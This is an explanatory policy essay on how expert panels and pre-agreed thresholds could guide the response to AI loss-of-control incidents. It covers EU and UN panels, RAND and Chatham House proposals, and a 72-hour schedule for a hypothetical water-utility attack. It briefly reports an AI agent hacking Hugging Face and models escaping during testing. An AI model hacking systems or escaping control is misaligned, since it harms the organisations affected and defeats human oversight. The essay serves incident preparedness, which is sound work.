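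The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but issuing it takes a simple majority of all members, or 31 of the 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide what to do, or two weeks from receiving further information if it requests any. The regulation doesn't require probabilities from members or specify how to combine them. It lets the panel vote by silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects. This is quick, but a member who hasn't seen the proposal counts as agreeing.

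Getting evidence is harder. The member in charge of the task needs the support of 20 members to request a developer's documents, and the AI Office can take two weeks to process the request before the developer receives it. Only that member and two contributors may then read the documents. At least 28 of the 31 votes for an alert would therefore come from people who hadn't read them. Even a large majority might add little to the judgement of the three who had.

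The EU's scientific panel was slow to respond in the first real case. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, days before the EU gained its power to demand access to models on 2 August 2026. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people at the time, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The panel held a special meeting on such incidents on 9 October, more than ten weeks after the breach. It has since contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Some of the delay is understandable because the panel was only a few months old. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also reports uncertainty about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

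The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, assessed the same breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel published it on 21 September, about eight weeks after the breach. That was soon enough to inform world leaders meeting in New York that week, but too late to help anyone contain the incident.

Other arrangements exist only as proposals. The table compares them with the EU's panel.

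| Arrangement | Who convenes the experts | Who decides what to do | Method for combining judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | its own members or the Commission | the AI Office and the Commission | majority vote on alerts |
| RAND recommendations, 2025 | not settled | developers and governments | none among the main recommendations |
| International escalation criteria, 2026 | not settled | whoever applies the criteria sorts the incident | a flowchart with eight criteria |
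| Sketch of the first 72 hours, August 2026 | a body that governments and developers agree on beforehand | accountable officials | none, but the report keeps disagreements |
| Chatham House rapid-response teams | allied countries' AI safety institutes | governments, with emergency powers | none |

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear threshold at which a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

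Gomez and colleagues offer such a threshold in a flowchart that sorts incidents into "escalate" (coordinate internationally), "alert" (share information or offer support) and "discard". It escalates three kinds of incident even without confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; theft of a model's weights; and loss of control by the developer. The water case probably fits none of these, because the developer can still cut off access. It would probably count as a near miss and lead to an alert.

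When Gomez and colleagues tried the flowchart on ten past incidents, five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". They both designed the flowchart and did the sorting, so the test doesn't show that other people would get the same results. Two of the escalations also look doubtful. They attribute these to a severity score of at least 4 out of 5, but also report that neither incident reached 4 in any category on the quantified scale. A flowchart like this still needs a way to combine the judgements of people who score an incident differently.

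The August sketch is an informal proposal that assigns tasks to each stage of the first three days. The developer preserves evidence in the first six hours, an independent evaluator checks the developer's account by hour 24, experts assess the consequences by hour 48, and officials then handle public communication. The decision stays with officials throughout. The proposed report would rank the possible explanations and give a confidence level for each conclusion, but the sketch doesn't explain how several experts should arrive at these judgments.

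### A schedule for 72 hours

The schedule below starts at 9 am on Tuesday and needs twelve experts. The organisers should have about twice that many on call, since some will be travelling, ill or busy with the incident. The organisers of the cybersecurity workshop on malware lost most of the people they invited. Everyone on the list should already have passed security checks, declared their interests and practised with the questionnaire.

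| Hours | Step | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | The developer preserves the logs and the exact version of the model; staff call the experts | assumption, as in the August sketch |
| 3–12 | Staff write an evidence pack and five questions; two outside specialists check the wording | assumption |
| 6–36 | A second team tries to reproduce the break-in | assumption |
| 24–26 | Experts read the evidence pack | assumption |
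| 26–27½ | Experts privately give first estimates and written reasons | partly achieved: the workshop allowed 7½ minutes a question for reading and estimating |
| 27½–30 | Staff pool the estimates, merge the reasons and send everyone the same summary | assumption |
| 48–50 | Experts hear the test result and hold one discussion | achieved: the workshop allowed 5 minutes a question, compared with 24 here |
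| 50–50½ | Experts privately give second estimates | achieved: the workshop allowed 2½ minutes a question |
| 50½–56 | Staff write the report, dissenters add their reasons, and someone recalculates every figure | assumption |
| 56–60 | Security staff and the developer check the report for dangerous details | assumption |
| 60–72 | Reserve | – |

Each expert works for a total of about six hours. The experts make private estimates, see shared feedback and hold a single discussion, following remedies for herding and anchoring that experiments support. An official who needs an answer before the 72 hours are up can have the first estimates at hour 30.

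Experts have given estimates on this timescale before, but under easier conditions. In the La Réunion volcanic exercise, they produced results in two days after a year of preparation. The nine hours for the evidence pack are the least certain part of the schedule, because somebody has to understand the evidence before summarising it. The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice results had two weeks. If the evidence is a long mathematical argument, the panel may have to report on Friday that it doesn't yet know whether the finding is real, and give estimates for both possibilities.

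For the water case, the five questions could be:

1. How likely is the second team to reproduce the break-in?
2. If it does, how likely is someone to use the model to interrupt a water supply within 30 days, with access unchanged?
3. If it does, how likely is this if the developer suspends the model for everyone?
4. If it does, how likely is this if the developer only warns the utilities privately?
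5. Which action do you recommend, and how many times worse than a suspension would a successful attack be?

The test result should settle the first question by Wednesday night. If the result is late, officials can multiply the other probabilities by the one given for the first question. This calculation ignores attacks by other routes.

The second and third questions show how much a suspension would achieve. The earlier rule for suspending the model assumed that doing so would remove the danger completely, but an attacker may already have copied what the model did. The rule then becomes:

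suspend if (risk with access − risk after suspension) > cost of suspension / size of harm.

If the panel estimates a 30% risk of an attack with access to the model and 22% after suspension, suspending it lowers the risk by 8 percentage points. An official who thinks an attack would be ten times as bad as the suspension needs a reduction of more than 10 points, and so should leave the model on sale, even though a 30% risk sounds alarming. The answers to the fifth question show how each expert weighs the harm.

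Officials will often want one answer. The report can give them one without hiding the panel's disagreement if they say beforehand what level of risk would change their decision. Suppose they choose 10%, and the twelve final answers to the second question are 5, 8, 9, 12, 15, 18, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50 and 60%. The report could begin, "Our pooled estimate is 24%. Nine of us put the risk above 10%, and three put it below." It would then give the lowest and highest answers, the first-round answers, and a paragraph from the three who dissent. The organisers should choose between the mean and the median before Tuesday, because the two can differ, as they do here, where the mean is 24% and the median is only 19%.

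### Access, independence and secrecy

Companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail, as Chatham House points out in proposals for managing an AI crisis. In the water case, the panel needs the developer's logs and must learn from the utilities which version of the software they run. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, notes that confidentiality clauses typically stop companies from seeing each other's data. The contracts should already contain an exception for emergencies, because there won't be time to renegotiate hundreds of them once one begins.

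According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's view is that developers should track and document relevant information continuously, because much of it may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident.

The people who understand the model best usually work for the company that built it. The EU's rules keep employees of AI developers off its panel, along with anyone whose contract with a developer could affect their independence. The European Commission also publishes the members' declarations of interest. These rules are sensible, but a panel chosen under them may misread the logs. The developer's engineers could answer the panel's questions during the discussion without giving estimates themselves. They should answer in front of the whole panel so that every expert hears the same thing.

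There are so few independent experts that panels will share members. Yoshua Bengio, for example, co-chairs the United Nations panel and sits on the EU's. If the two panels agreed about an emergency, officials should not treat their agreement as two fully independent opinions.

Adding experts also increases the risk of a leak. If each person who knows the secret has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11% with twelve people and 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45% with sixty. This is a good reason to show the evidence to only twelve members of a large panel, but not to show it to only three and let the others vote without seeing it.

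Only some of the experts need the dangerous details. An expert on the criminal groups that attack utilities needs to know what the model achieved, how reliably, and how much skill a user would need, but not the exact commands. Staff could put the commands in a separate annexe for the few members who check the technical claims. Those members should also say whether the summary the others rely on is fair, because the others can't check it.

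Legal review could also slow the panel down. The Commission says that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal cautions that this may not hold in practice. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 settles a question listed in The Future Society's summary: whether disclosure should trigger automatic penalties or other regulatory action, or just add to the record. A developer that fears a penalty will be tempted to have its lawyers read every log before the panel does, which could easily take up the first day. The experts also need legal protection for estimates they give in good faith, as the L'Aquila trial showed.

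### Acting on thresholds agreed in advance

Governments could avoid most of these problems by agreeing beforehand that certain events lead to certain actions, without calling a panel, much as countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Chatham House recommends emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions, limited by courts and transparency rules. Zhang and colleagues want China to require developers to commit to particular safety measures once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. A voluntary Chinese framework already uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that a model shouldn't cross.

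In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha proposes a public registry to which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would submit if-then plans. Each plan would state a trigger, an action and the resources for carrying it out. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its trigger occurred.

The case for setting thresholds in advance is strong. They take almost no time to apply, and people set them before they know whose product will be at stake. An official can't pick an expert for a favourable answer, and panellists can't follow one another's judgements. Everyone else also knows what to expect. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing when they didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe was, even though they wanted the group to succeed.

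But somebody still has to decide whether an event has crossed the threshold. A rule might suspend any model that breaks into critical infrastructure unaided, but the experts in the water case may disagree about whether the model acted unaided. A rule can also miss events its writers didn't foresee. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

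Mengesha acknowledges that badly set triggers are harmful, because false alarms destroy their credibility and missed incidents let damage build up. Suppose officials receive 40 alarming reports a year, four of them real. A trigger that catches three of the four and also fires on a quarter of the other 36 would suspend twelve models, nine of them by mistake. Companies would soon press for a weaker trigger. Mengesha expects them to resist fixed triggers anyway, because ambiguity gives them more freedom and bargaining power.

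A trigger could instead impose a 72-hour pause while a panel works. If the chance of an attack over 30 days is 30% and the risk is constant, the chance over three days is 1 − 0.7^(3/30), or about 3.5%. The pause would cost about a tenth as much as a month's suspension and prevent about a ninth as much risk, so its length alone makes it little better value. Its main advantage is that officials would know much more by the end. If the panel's tests exposed the false alarms, the nine mistaken suspensions would each last three days instead of a month.

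Experts can also help set the thresholds before an emergency, when they have weeks or months to do it. If a panel had already rated the eight versions of the water case and Wednesday night's test matched one, officials would have a recommended action at hour 36. The panel could then spend Thursday on whatever the earlier ratings left out.
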